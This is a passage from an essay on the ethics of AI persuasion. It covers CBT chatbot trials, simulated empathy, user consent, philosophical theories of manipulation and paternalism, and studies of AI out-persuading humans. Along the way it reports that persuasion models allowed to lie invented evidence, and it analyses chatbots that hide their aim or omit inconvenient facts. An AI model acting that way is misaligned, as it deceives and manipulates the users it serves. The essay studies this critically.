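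The meta-analysis by Yuan and colleagues, published in November 2026, combined ten trials of CBT chatbots with 1,301 participants. People who used the chatbots ended with less severe depressive symptoms than the comparison groups, by 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = −0.40). Eight of the trials also measured anxiety, and the combined effect was close to zero (*d* = −0.03). One possible reason is that the chatbots offered too few exposure exercises, a common treatment for anxiety.

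The effect on depression varied a lot around the average. Yuan and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new, similar trial could plausibly be anywhere from a large benefit to a modest harm, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Eight of the ten chatbots selected their replies from prepared material, so the average mostly describes an older kind of program than Therabot, which their analysis did not include.

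Newer chatbots do not clearly do better. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI. The meta-analysis found a smaller effect on depression, 0.21 standard deviations, and no significant effect on anxiety. A stricter calculation could not rule out that the effect on depression was zero, and 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

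### What a waitlist can and cannot show

Depression often eases without treatment, and people tend to sign up for a trial when they feel especially bad. A waitlist group shows how much they would have improved over the same weeks anyway. Without one, the researchers might have credited Therabot with the whole 6.13-point drop.

But comparing Therabot's users with people on a waitlist cannot show which part of the treatment helped. The users got CBT, daily reminders, attentive replies at any hour and a reason to expect improvement, and the people waiting got none of these. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so their hopes may have influenced their answers. And because no comparison group got human therapy or a self-help book, the trial cannot show whether Therabot is better or worse than either.

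Waitlists can also make a treatment look more effective than it would in ordinary practice. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) compared 333 trials of therapies with some human support. The average effect was 0.95 standard deviations in trials with a waitlist and 0.63 in trials where the comparison group received usual care. People on waitlists probably improved less, presumably in part because usual care can include real treatment. Another suggestion is that people who know help is coming put off making changes until it arrives.

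None of these trials shows which part works, and that uncertainty matters more for the ethics than the exact size of the effect. If disputing a user's thoughts produces most of the benefit, a deployer can argue that people who want to feel better need to accept some challenge to their beliefs. That argument is much weaker if most of the benefit comes from having somewhere to talk.

### Warmth, encouragement and feeling understood

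Much of what a therapist does isn't argument, such as listening, remembering what the person said last week, praising small efforts and making it easier to talk about something shameful. This may account for a large share of the benefit. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an estimate, based on face-to-face supportive therapy, that nearly a third of the improvement in depression comes from spontaneous recovery and nearly half from factors that aren't specific to any one technique.

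Therabot's designers built it to express empathy and validate feelings as well as suggest exercises. Users rated their working alliance with it, meaning their sense of trust and collaboration, about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend."

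Chatbots may be better at sounding warm than at the more technical work of therapy. In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) describes how researchers scored chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots showed remarkable empathy but had trouble adapting CBT techniques to the individual.

The trial by So and colleagues comes closest to testing what warmth adds. They randomly assigned 1,187 adults to a waitlist or to one of two versions of the same six-week CBT program. In one version, an animated character responded to the worksheet with sympathetic comments and the software gave advice on filling it in. In the other, the character gave neutral replies such as "Uh-huh."

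Average depression scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, but people who received the AI feedback were more likely to keep taking part each week. Those who received a sympathetic comment in the first week were especially likely to continue, while advice made no significant difference. The type of comment was not randomly assigned, and people who wrote more in the first week may have triggered more comments.

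If a chatbot's warmth mainly keeps people doing the exercises, it affects their beliefs indirectly, because the exercises change how they think. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the effect depended mostly on evidence. Someone who is depressed may need encouragement before they can consider evidence.

### Does simulated empathy mislead people who know it is simulated?

Most therapeutic chatbots identify themselves as software. Their users know that no person is replying, yet the chatbot still writes "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful." A Swedish team misled patients about the source of the feedback they received, but whether researchers may do that is a separate question.

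One answer is that nobody is misled. People cry at films without believing the characters exist, and a user can find comfort in a kind sentence without believing the software feels anything. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025), a review of 101 articles, found that some authors argue even imitation empathy may be enough to help a person reach an insight. Human therapists also sometimes perform empathy when they are tired or distracted. Some users may open up more because they know no person is there to judge them.

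The other answer is that what people know does not always determine how they react. People automatically attribute human qualities to machines, and some authors in the review worry that users will come to believe the chatbot cares about them. They may grow attached to it, then feel foolish or abandoned when reminded what it is. Some patients may still believe there is a person behind the screen even after the chatbot has said otherwise. On this view, telling users once at the start that they are talking to software does not undo the effect of hundreds of messages written as if by a friend.

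Both answers are partly right, because a warm message can suggest more than one thing. A chatbot might tell the woman who thinks she always fails people, "That sounds painful." This acknowledges what she wrote, and it hardly matters whether anyone feels sympathy. "You're clearly a very caring person" assesses her character. From an old friend, it would be evidence against her thought, because the friend has known her for years. The chatbot has only what she has typed to go on, and it might have praised almost anyone who typed something similar. She can be fully aware that it is a machine and still give the compliment more weight than it deserves.

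A deployer could keep most of the warmth and avoid this problem by having the chatbot acknowledge users' feelings and encourage their efforts without claiming to have feelings or vouching for their character. Another proposal in the review would let users choose a "deception mode" in which the chatbot seems more human. That would respect the wishes of people who find a humanlike companion more helpful, but they may not foresee how attached they will become.

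### What the user has agreed to

Someone who downloads a CBT app has usually agreed to a goal, feeling better, and to a general method, examining their thoughts with the help of software. Participants in the standard conspiracy experiment agreed to considerably less, since they did not know that the AI would try to change their minds.

But users can't agree in advance to every belief the program might change, because neither they nor the deployer know which thoughts will come up. The same is true of human therapy, where a patient who came about insomnia may find herself discussing whether her father loved her. If she goes quiet or looks doubtful, though, a good therapist will notice and can ask whether she wants to continue. A chatbot that receives only text will miss most of these signs.

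How much the user has agreed to also depends on the format. With a worksheet or a tool like Woebot's Thought Challenger, the user picks a thought and asks for help with it, which comes close to agreeing to that change. In open conversation, the chatbot may treat a belief the user mentions only in passing as a distortion to correct. For example, it may challenge the remark "my brother is selfish" when the user was only explaining why the brother missed dinner.

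Users may also overestimate how much support and guidance a chatbot can provide, which Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues describe as a "therapeutic misconception." In *The Digital Mirror*, Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues (2026) recommend treating fully automated chatbots as self-help tools and avoiding labels such as "AI therapist." People tend to defer to therapists, so a user who thinks of the chatbot as one may accept its view of her thoughts because she assumes it has training and experience that it lacks.

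### When guilt or anger is not a symptom

A person's general agreement to be helped to feel better works well enough as consent to changing a belief like "I always fail people," but less well when the painful feeling comes from a value the person holds or from a real problem.

Suppose a religious man works on the Sabbath to keep his job and tells a chatbot that he feels guilty. CBT calls rigid rules about oneself "should statements" and lists them among the common distortions. The chatbot could treat "I should not have worked" as one of these and help him adopt a more flexible rule. He might well feel better, but he asked for relief from misery, not for advice on whether to keep the Sabbath. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues report a similar concern, that a chatbot may recommend treatment based on assumed values that the patient does not share.

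Therapeutic chatbots should also be able to address some religious guilt. Some people confess the same small fault dozens of times and cannot believe they are forgiven, even when their own clergy tell them to stop. Clinicians call this scrupulosity and often treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A chatbot that refused to discuss religious guilt out of respect for religion would not help these people.

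A reasonable approach is to compare the guilt with the person's own standards. The chatbot could ask the man what his tradition teaches about working out of necessity, or about forgiveness. If he thinks God will never forgive him and his religion teaches the opposite, the chatbot can point out the conflict without taking a position on the religion. Some users want to question the standards themselves, for instance because they are leaving a strict community, but they can tell the chatbot that.

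The same problem arises with guilt that is not religious. *AI Therapy Bot Reduces Caregiver Guilt and Fatigue* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a chatbot for people who care for children and counts reduced guilt among its benefits. Caregivers probably blame themselves for many things that are not their fault. But a father who has been shouting at his son may have good reason to feel guilty, and the guilt may be what makes him stop. A drop in his guilt score would look like an improvement whether or not the guilt was warranted.

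Anger at a partner is harder, because the belief concerns someone who isn't there. A woman might tell a chatbot that her partner never listens and has been reading her messages. Professionals who reviewed a cognitive restructuring chatbot saw it treat normal anger as a distortion, and a chatbot could easily do the same here by calling "never" an exaggeration, suggesting a more balanced thought and finishing with a breathing exercise. Her anger would fade and her depression score might fall, while her partner went on reading her messages. The trial would record this as a success because the PHQ-9 measures symptoms.

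Agreeing with her can also influence what she believes. Cavalera and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to mirror their users, whereas a skilled therapist sometimes deliberately offers a different interpretation, which they call a "calibrated mismatch." The chatbot has heard only her side, so if it agrees that her partner is controlling, it may strengthen a belief that is unfair to him. She didn't ask it to do that, or to calm her down.

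The chatbot could instead ask her what she wants from the conversation. She might want to calm down before talking to her partner, work out whether her anger is fair, or decide what to do about the messages. Her answer would give the chatbot much more specific permission than installing the app did. Asking before every exercise would be tiring, especially for someone who is depressed and finds decisions difficult. It makes more sense to ask when a thought involves the user's values or another person's conduct. For a thought like "I always fail people," the user's choice of an exercise can count as permission to try to change it.

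## When does persuasion violate a person's autonomy?

Persuasion most clearly violates a person's autonomy when it bypasses their judgment, as a lie or a guilt trip does. A chatbot that offers only true facts and sound arguments seems to respect that autonomy, because it gives the person something to judge. But several philosophers argue that even honest reasons can wrong the person who receives them, for example when that person didn't want them or when the persuader leaves out inconvenient evidence. AI adds another problem because it can produce arguments faster than people can assess them.

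### The common view

The usual defense of rational persuasion starts from the idea that people are autonomous when they govern themselves by their own reasoning. Rational persuasion engages that reasoning instead of bypassing it, as manipulation does. It seems to follow that manipulation is objectionable but persuading someone with good reasons is not, however effective those reasons are.

This view has a long history. Cholbi (2016) points out that John Stuart Mill, who opposed interfering with people for their own good in the nineteenth century, ruled out compulsion and control but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. The view also fits ordinary experience, since someone who hears a good argument can still think it over and reject it.

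In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) set out conditions for a clear case of rational persuasion. One person intentionally gets another to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons for it, and the other adopts it because they recognize at least some of those reasons. A reason here is a fact that counts in favor of the attitude, so invented evidence doesn't qualify. A chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories could meet these conditions if its facts were true and they were what changed the user's mind. Mitchell and Douglas still argue that such persuasion can be pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless other considerations outweigh the objection to it.

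According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away people's autonomy. She argues that people who fall for a trick still make a choice, and that autonomous people often accept a little manipulation, as in courtship. A possible reply is that people need accurate beliefs to achieve the goals they have chosen, so a lie makes them less autonomous even though the choice is still theirs.

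That reply depends on a broad idea of autonomy. If autonomy covers more than the ability to choose, it probably also covers deciding what to think about and when. Honest arguments can interfere with those decisions, which is a problem for the common view.

### Does a chatbot manipulate people if it uses only true facts?

Suppose a debunking chatbot never says anything false, but its users have read that it is "neutral," as participants did in the conspiracy experiments, and don't know that it has been instructed to change their minds. Philosophers have several theories of manipulation, and whether the chatbot manipulates its users depends on which theory is right.

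Perhaps the most natural theory is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine. The chatbot that presents evidence about the moon landing doesn't, because the evidence can only affect users who read it and think about it. But a strict version of this theory doesn't count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, since they work on people who are thinking well. A looser version, which counts every non-rational influence, would also count dressing up for a job interview.

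Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people accept a lot of testimony without consciously reasoning about it, and that influencing them this way is unlikely to be manipulation. This matters for debunking because users take most of a chatbot's claims on trust.

A popular variant defines manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, hold that a manipulated person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Users can see the chatbot's arguments but not its instructions. Some philosophers think a hidden intention is enough to make influence manipulative, because people who don't know what a speaker wants may not consider whether to resist. On their view, the "neutral" chatbot manipulates its users, but the same chatbot would not if it announced its aim.

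Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because people can notice manipulation and still fall for it. Visitors to a house for sale may know why the agent has been baking cookies and still be swayed by the smell. Klenk also worries that the definition puts the burden on victims to get better at spotting manipulation. With chatbots, it would also mean that a deployer could post a notice and nothing the chatbot then did would count as manipulation.

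Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a fixation on something unimportant. On this view, a chatbot that uses facts to support a true conclusion does not seem to manipulate users about the conspiracy, but it could still leave them with a false belief about its own impartiality.

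An AI could also mislead people by omission. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion but knows a true fact that the listener would take as evidence against it. The persuader thinks the fact would lead the listener astray, so deliberately leaves it out, and the listener has no strong reason to expect the omission. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation."

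Suppose a user believes that the CIA is secretly drugging the water supply. A chatbot accurately explains why this is very unlikely but doesn't mention that the CIA really did drug people without their knowledge in the MK Ultra experiments, a fact the user would surely have wanted to weigh. Breakey argues that an omission like this disrespects the listener as a thinker, and that the listener can't have consented to it, because it only works on people who don't know about it.

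There are exceptions. Nobody expects a salesperson to argue for a rival's product, and a persuader who is short of time may reasonably put the most important points first. But it is hard to excuse a chatbot for lack of time when it writes several hundred words in seconds, and its users have no reason to treat it as an advocate if the deployer has called it neutral. The chatbot could avoid the problem by bringing up MK Ultra and explaining why it doesn't support the theory about the water.

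Mitchell raises the related concern that targeted online campaigns can mislead people by choosing who sees which arguments, even when all the persuasion is rational. A chatbot that tailors its replies chooses arguments separately for every user.

Another theory is that manipulation is a kind of pressure, weaker than coercion, that makes refusing unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. A chatbot that supplies facts applies little pressure if the user can close the window. It would apply more if it kept sending messages after the user said no.

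Persistent persuasion can be wrong without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for themselves and has said the arguments are unwelcome. This seems excessive but not manipulative. If that is right, the common view that persuasion is acceptable as long as it isn't manipulative is incomplete.

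Klenk's own theory defines manipulation as influence by a method chosen to be effective, but not to reveal reasons to the other person. A manipulator doesn't have to want to deceive anyone, and may just not care whether the method shows people a reason. Klenk applies the idea to systems without intentions by asking what a feature is for. The function of a "watch next video" button, for example, may be to keep people watching, whether or not they have any reason to.

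This theory raises the most serious objection to the debunking chatbot. Under it, a deployer who uses true facts still manipulates users if it chose the facts because they scored best in testing, and would have used flattery had flattery scored better. It doesn't manipulate them if it uses facts because facts help people see what is true. The standard instruction in the conspiracy experiments, to persuade users "very effectively," specifies an effect and doesn't mention reasons. The version that asked only for accurate information specifies the kind of reasons to give users but not the effect to have on them.

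Two similar conversations can differ in this way. Klenk accepts that the words alone can't show which is which, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. The difference also matters in practice, because a chatbot built only to be effective will use whatever else works when it runs out of facts, and the models that Costello and colleagues allowed to lie did invent evidence.

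A deployer doesn't need a definition of manipulation, which philosophers may never agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's suggestion that it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. With this chatbot, the most likely problems are the hidden aim and the missing evidence. The deployer could fix both and keep all the true facts.

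### Can offering someone reasons be paternalistic?

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving people reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the persuader acts out of distrust in the other person's agency, conveys that distrust by doing so, and intrudes on something that is the other person's to decide.

Mitchell and Douglas illustrate the idea with Bertha, who has just discovered that she is pregnant and isn't sure whether to have an abortion. She has time to think. Alice, an acquaintance, immediately gives her excellent reasons for one option. Alice tells no lies, and Bertha is free to ignore her. But Bertha now has to consider Alice's arguments before she has worked out her own view, and Alice has acted as though Bertha couldn't manage that alone. Mitchell and Douglas draw on Tsai's comparison with a teacher, who may do well to hold back an opinion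 at first so students can think for themselves.

Reasons can also come too late. If Bertha has already acted on her decision, Alice's arguments may only make her doubt her ability to decide. A close friend would have more latitude, partly because a friend is likely to know what Bertha values.

Tsai's conditions fit some uses of persuasive AI better than others. A depressed user who picks a thought to work on has invited the AI to challenge it. Arguing with a parent about vaccinating a child intrudes less than arguing about the parent's own body would. It is less clear whether a conspiracy believer has a similar claim to be left alone. Who destroyed the World Trade Center is a matter of fact, and other people have a stake in what the public believes about it. Still, people who came to take a survey can reasonably think it is up to them whether to spend the next eight minutes defending their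 beliefs.

The condition about conveying distrust makes more sense if an act can express distrust without its target noticing, as when relatives quietly arrange things so that an aunt never handles money. Otherwise, hiding the fact that an AI was supposed to change users' minds would make the persuasion more respectful, because users would receive no message that anyone lacks confidence in them. Concealment can hardly have that effect. Users who later read the chatbot's instructions would have the same grounds for feeling insulted as the aunt would if she found out.

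In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, Davis (2017) agrees with Tsai that offering reasons can be objectionable, but thinks the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. Davis reads Tsai as saying that it lies in undermining the value of the person's life.

The two accounts give different answers when the persuader thinks highly of the other person. Suppose a man tells a health service's chatbot that he has heard enough about vaccines for now, and it sends him another excellent argument the next morning. Even if nobody at the health service thinks he is foolish, on Davis's account something is still wrong, because he said no. Someone who enjoys arguing and asks a chatbot to attack their favorite theory would have much less to complain about, even if the designers thought people who believed the theory were gullible.

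Another objection to Tsai is that offering reasons interferes with very little. If it is paternalistic at all, it is epistemic paternalism, because it affects a person's inquiry, and a new argument only gives the inquirer one more thing to consider. Perhaps Alice's fault was her haste or presumption rather than her reasons. This objection works well for a single remark from an acquaintance, but less well for an AI system that picks the subject, sets the pace and supplies most of the evidence, because such a system shapes a large part of the inquiry.

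Refusing to argue can be disrespectful too. Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that people have a prima facie duty, which other considerations can override, not to give up out of distrust on persuading others. Galley is writing about persuasion on moral matters, but the point also applies to vaccines. A health service that decided evidence couldn't change certain parents' minds, and so sent them only appointment reminders, would show them less respect than one that explained its case. So Tsai's argument can't support a general rule against trying to change people's minds.

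### Whose distrust is it when the speaker is an AI?

Alice has a motive, and Bertha could ask her about it. A chatbot probably doesn't have a motive of the kind Tsai has in mind, and the people who built it have usually never heard of the user.

A deployer can decide that people should lose a certain belief without distrusting their judgment. A health service may think that parents have heard rumors but haven't seen the evidence, in which case it is filling a gap in their information. It would be distrusting their judgment if it thought they had seen the evidence and couldn't be relied on to weigh it properly. The chatbot's design can be a clue to which of these the service believes, because a service that trusts parents' judgment has little reason to hide its aim or leave out rare side effects.

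Deployers also tend to have views about groups rather than individuals. The researchers in the conspiracy experiments selected people by their survey answers. Some users might find this less insulting than an acquaintance's doubts because nobody singled them out, while others might find it more insulting because nobody asked whether they had thought the matter through themselves. The model did receive each person's reasons, but as something to rebut.

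Sometimes no one will have the motive. A company might test fifty prompts, keep the one that changes the most minds, and never notice that it makes the chatbot talk down to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same difficulty with manipulation by algorithms. One proposal is to trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it, even if they never intended it. A deployer could be responsible for a condescending chatbot in the same way.

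It may be simpler not to require a distrustful motive. On some theories of paternalism, an act is paternalistic because it expresses the idea that somebody else knows better, whatever the person behind it was thinking. Davis's account doesn't require a distrustful motive either. Either approach is easier to apply to an AI than one that depends on motive, because an outsider can read the instructions and the conversation and check whether the chatbot continued after the user asked it to stop.

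### Beliefs that people have reasons to keep

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall argues that for many political beliefs, there is no fully respectful way to talk someone out of them. The argument rests on two claims about psychology. People maintain many of these beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to whether they are true, such as keeping their friends. People also treat the beliefs as a sign of their own competence at judging evidence, so a challenge threatens their self-respect or reputation.

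A man might have made most of his friends in a group that thinks the US government carried out the September 11 attacks, and be proud of the hundreds of hours he has spent on research. Marshall thinks anyone trying to change the man's mind has three options.

A persuader can present the evidence and ignore the needs that a person's belief serves. Marshall calls this insensitive, because it interferes with something the person is doing for a legitimate purpose. Raising those needs openly, perhaps by telling him that he only believes this because he would be lonely without the group, is uncivil. The persuader can also take the needs into account without saying so, for instance by praising the person's independence of mind so that he feels safe enough to change his mind. This is manipulation, because it treats his needs as tools for changing his belief.

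Marshall's main example of manipulation is a respected form of political canvassing. The canvassers exchange personal stories with voters and listen without judging them, to reduce prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants. A conversation of about ten minutes can have effects that last for months. Marshall objects that the canvassers seem open-minded about the issue when they are not, and that they don't disclose their training in how stories lower people's defenses. The good they do may justify the method, but Marshall thinks voters still have some reasonable grounds to resent it.

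One could make a similar complaint about describing the debunking AI as "non-judgmental". But the usual debunking chatbot seems to work mainly through evidence, so it is more insensitive than manipulative. It tells the man about the melting point of steel and ignores what will happen to his friendships.

How serious this is depends on whether Marshall is right about psychology. If a few minutes of evidence can weaken a conspiracy belief, many believers presumably care about evidence. Marshall can answer that maintaining a belief includes choosing where to look and whom to talk to. Someone might respond sensibly to facts a chatbot presents and still have avoided those facts for years because of what they stood to lose. The trials can't rule this out, because they measured how far belief fell, not why people had kept it for so long. Marshall's argument is much weaker for a parent who wonders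 whether her daughter is too young for a vaccine, since her social life probably doesn't depend on the answer.

Preventing harm to others can outweigh the disrespect Marshall describes. Fully informed consent can remove it, as can a loving or trusting relationship, in which people have helped each other through past mistakes. Marshall warns that faking such a relationship is a tempting way to manipulate people, and this is a particular risk with therapeutic chatbots that users come to treat as friends.

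Marshall also suggests gentler approaches. A persuader can aim lower, for example by trying to show only that there is some evidence on the other side. A persuader can also talk with people out of curiosity, without trying to produce any particular result. A blues musician did this for years with a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, who eventually left it. A chatbot can ask the same sort of open questions as the "street epistemologist". But if the deployer chose those questions because they weaken beliefs, the curiosity is a pretense, and Marshall thinks insincere openness can turn into manipulation.

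### Can too many arguments overwhelm a person's judgment?

The common view assumes that people can think about the reasons they are given. This is a fair assumption when one person talks to another, because speaking and typing take time. It is less safe with an AI that can write a page in a second.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against skilled human persuaders on 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human persuader shifted people's ratings compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI shifted them.

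| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made more factual claims but weren't significantly more persuasive, and the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

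In the fourth experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI's lead on policy questions seems to come mainly from how much it writes and how fast. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

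Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), offers some evidence that making more claims causes more persuasion. The study randomly assigned prompts to conversations, and the prompts that produced more claims also persuaded people more. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Akbulut and colleagues note that the richness of the facts mattered more in that study than personalization or model size.

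In the 2026 experiments, people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt the persuader had made things up (*r* = 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

The implications for autonomy depend on why extra claims persuade people, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle. Each claim may add a little weight to the case, as evidence should. Or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. That person would still be responding to a reason, although the AI found it by trying many.

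The more worrying possibility is that people treat the number of arguments, rather than their quality, as a sign that the case is strong. This rule makes some sense when arguments are hard to come by, because a person who can give twenty separate reasons has often looked into the subject. But an AI can give twenty reasons for almost anything, so the number it gives is little evidence that the case is strong.

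Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of counterarguments than the shorter, slower human messages did. Thinking of objections is a large part of assessing an argument, so someone who has no time to do it can barely assess the argument.

The follow-up results don't clearly support this worry. Earlier research suggests that changes in opinion fade faster when people make them without much thought, but the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. Among the people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

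Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that someone who has heard 37 relevant facts can judge better than someone who has heard 12, and that an encyclopedia doesn't violate its readers' autonomy by being long. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, but add that this depends on how accurate the AI is, what people would have heard otherwise, and whether they can absorb so much information.

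The encyclopedia comparison leaves out important differences, since readers of an encyclopedia look up what they want, stop when they like, and don't usually get facts that someone has selected to change their minds. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, locates the wrong in the setting and not in the persuasion itself. That seems right for the problem of volume, because the same 37 facts could be harmless in a leaflet that a parent reads over a weekend but overwhelming in a chat where each reply brings another screenful.

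A pace that leaves people unable to answer is objectionable, particularly if the deployer chose it for that reason, but quantity alone doesn't violate anyone's autonomy. Klenk's test is useful here because it focuses on why the AI writes 300 words: the user may need that much explanation, or longer replies may win more often.

A deployer could slow the AI down and shorten its replies without losing most of its effect. In the policy experiments, limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced its effect by about 4 points out of 14. In *Just the Facts*, shorter replies seemed to work about as well as longer ones. Shorter replies would also give users room to raise their actual objections, which may never come up when a chatbot makes 37 claims.

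## Can good results justify persuading people who have not agreed?

On an outcome-based view, good results can justify persuading people who haven't agreed, because a short conversation may correct a belief that would otherwise hurt them or somebody else. But a fair assessment also counts the harm of talking people out of true beliefs, the loss of trust in AI, and the good that a gentler method would have done. These considerations make hiding the aim harder to justify than the persuasion itself.

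### The case from results

False beliefs can harm people who don't hold them. A mother who wrongly believes that the HPV vaccine is dangerous may leave her daughter unprotected against several cancers. Many of the people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021 believed that the presidential election had been stolen.

False beliefs can also get in the way of good policy. In *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy*, McKenna describes a tension that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson identified. A government should base its policies on the scientific evidence, but in a democracy the public also has to broadly accept those policies. If enough people reject the evidence, the government may be unable to meet both requirements.

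AI makes persuasion cheaper. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate from political campaigning that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with traditional methods. A health service could presumably make similar savings. Asking permission first might reduce the benefit, since the people with the most harmful beliefs may be the least willing to talk about them.

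People don't usually need permission to disagree with each other. Terzian and Corbalán (2022), in *Our Epistemic Duties in Scenarios of Vaccine Mistrust*, argue that we generally have a duty to object when someone says that a COVID-19 vaccine might be dangerous. This supports having a chatbot disagree when a user raises such a worry. It gives less support to having a chatbot bring up vaccines itself or hide its purpose, because a person who objects to a friend's remark is responding to something the friend said, and does so openly.

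### Epistemic paternalism

One reason to correct somebody's beliefs is to prevent harm to others. Another is that the person will be better off knowing the truth, but a deployer who acts on this second reason without asking the person must defend epistemic paternalism.

In 1991, the philosopher Alvin Goldman made an influential argument that someone who controls the evidence and knows how it misleads people can sometimes help them by holding part of it back. His example is a trial in which a judge keeps jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes because they might give that evidence too much weight. The jurors have less information but a better chance of reaching the right verdict.

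In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that voluntary help may not be enough. People make predictable mistakes in reasoning and overestimate how well they reason. Most of us can therefore see why other people should take advice or use reasoning aids, but don't see why we should. If help is optional, many people who need it will turn it down. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that we are sometimes justified in interfering with other people's inquiry.

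Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, gives the example of Jerry, who is helping to choose new employees and doesn't realize that he is biased against women. His colleague Kate gives him CVs that don't reveal the applicants' sex. Asking Jerry first might not have worked, because people with a bias tend to deny having it.

A chatbot with a hidden aim of correcting conspiracy theories clearly meets two parts of the definition of epistemic paternalism, since it doesn't consult its users and it tries to improve their beliefs. It is less clear whether it interferes with their inquiry, because hearing an extra argument doesn't stop anyone from looking elsewhere. Elizabeth Jackson defines epistemic paternalism more narrowly, as withholding evidence from people without their consent to improve their beliefs. A chatbot would fit this definition if it left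 out the MK Ultra experiments for the user's benefit, but not if it only added facts.

Bondy (2024) argues in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?* that Tsai's central example of disrespectful persuasion falls short of ideal rational persuasion. If Bondy is right, persuasion by a patient and honest chatbot might need much less justification than persuasion by a secretive or overbearing one.

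The courtroom and hiring examples support hidden persuasion less well than they may seem to. Jurors can know that the judge is filtering the evidence, because the rules are public, and lawyers for both sides can argue about what to exclude. A chatbot would be more like the judge if its deployer published the chatbot's aim and its rules for omitting information. Kate's hiring method doesn't favor any particular applicant, whereas the deployer of a debunking chatbot has already decided what the user should conclude.

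Another difficulty is explaining why better beliefs are worth the interference. Croce describes a dilemma from the philosopher Emma Bullock. If true beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it might sometimes favor a comforting false belief. An inflated opinion of oneself, for instance, may protect against depression. If true beliefs are valuable for their own sake, the deployer has to explain why that value outweighs people's authority over their own lives.

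Ahlstrom-Vij tries to avoid weighing truth against other goods by proposing to interfere only when the other reasons also favor interfering, or at least don't count against it. In the vaccine case, the accuracy of the parent's beliefs and the child's health both favor correcting a false belief. But Bullock replies that there is always a reason against interfering, because it overrides the person's authority. If Bullock is right, someone still has to weigh the reasons against each other.

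Good results sometimes seem to clearly justify overriding a person's wishes. Croce imagines a patient who donates bone marrow and asks not to hear about any side effects. The operation goes well, and the doctor, who knows that the patient worries about illness, passes on the good news anyway. Croce thinks it reasonable to suppose that the benefit justifies ignoring the request. The doctor's knowledge of the patient supports that judgment, but a deployer usually has to make one decision about thousands of strangers.

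### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

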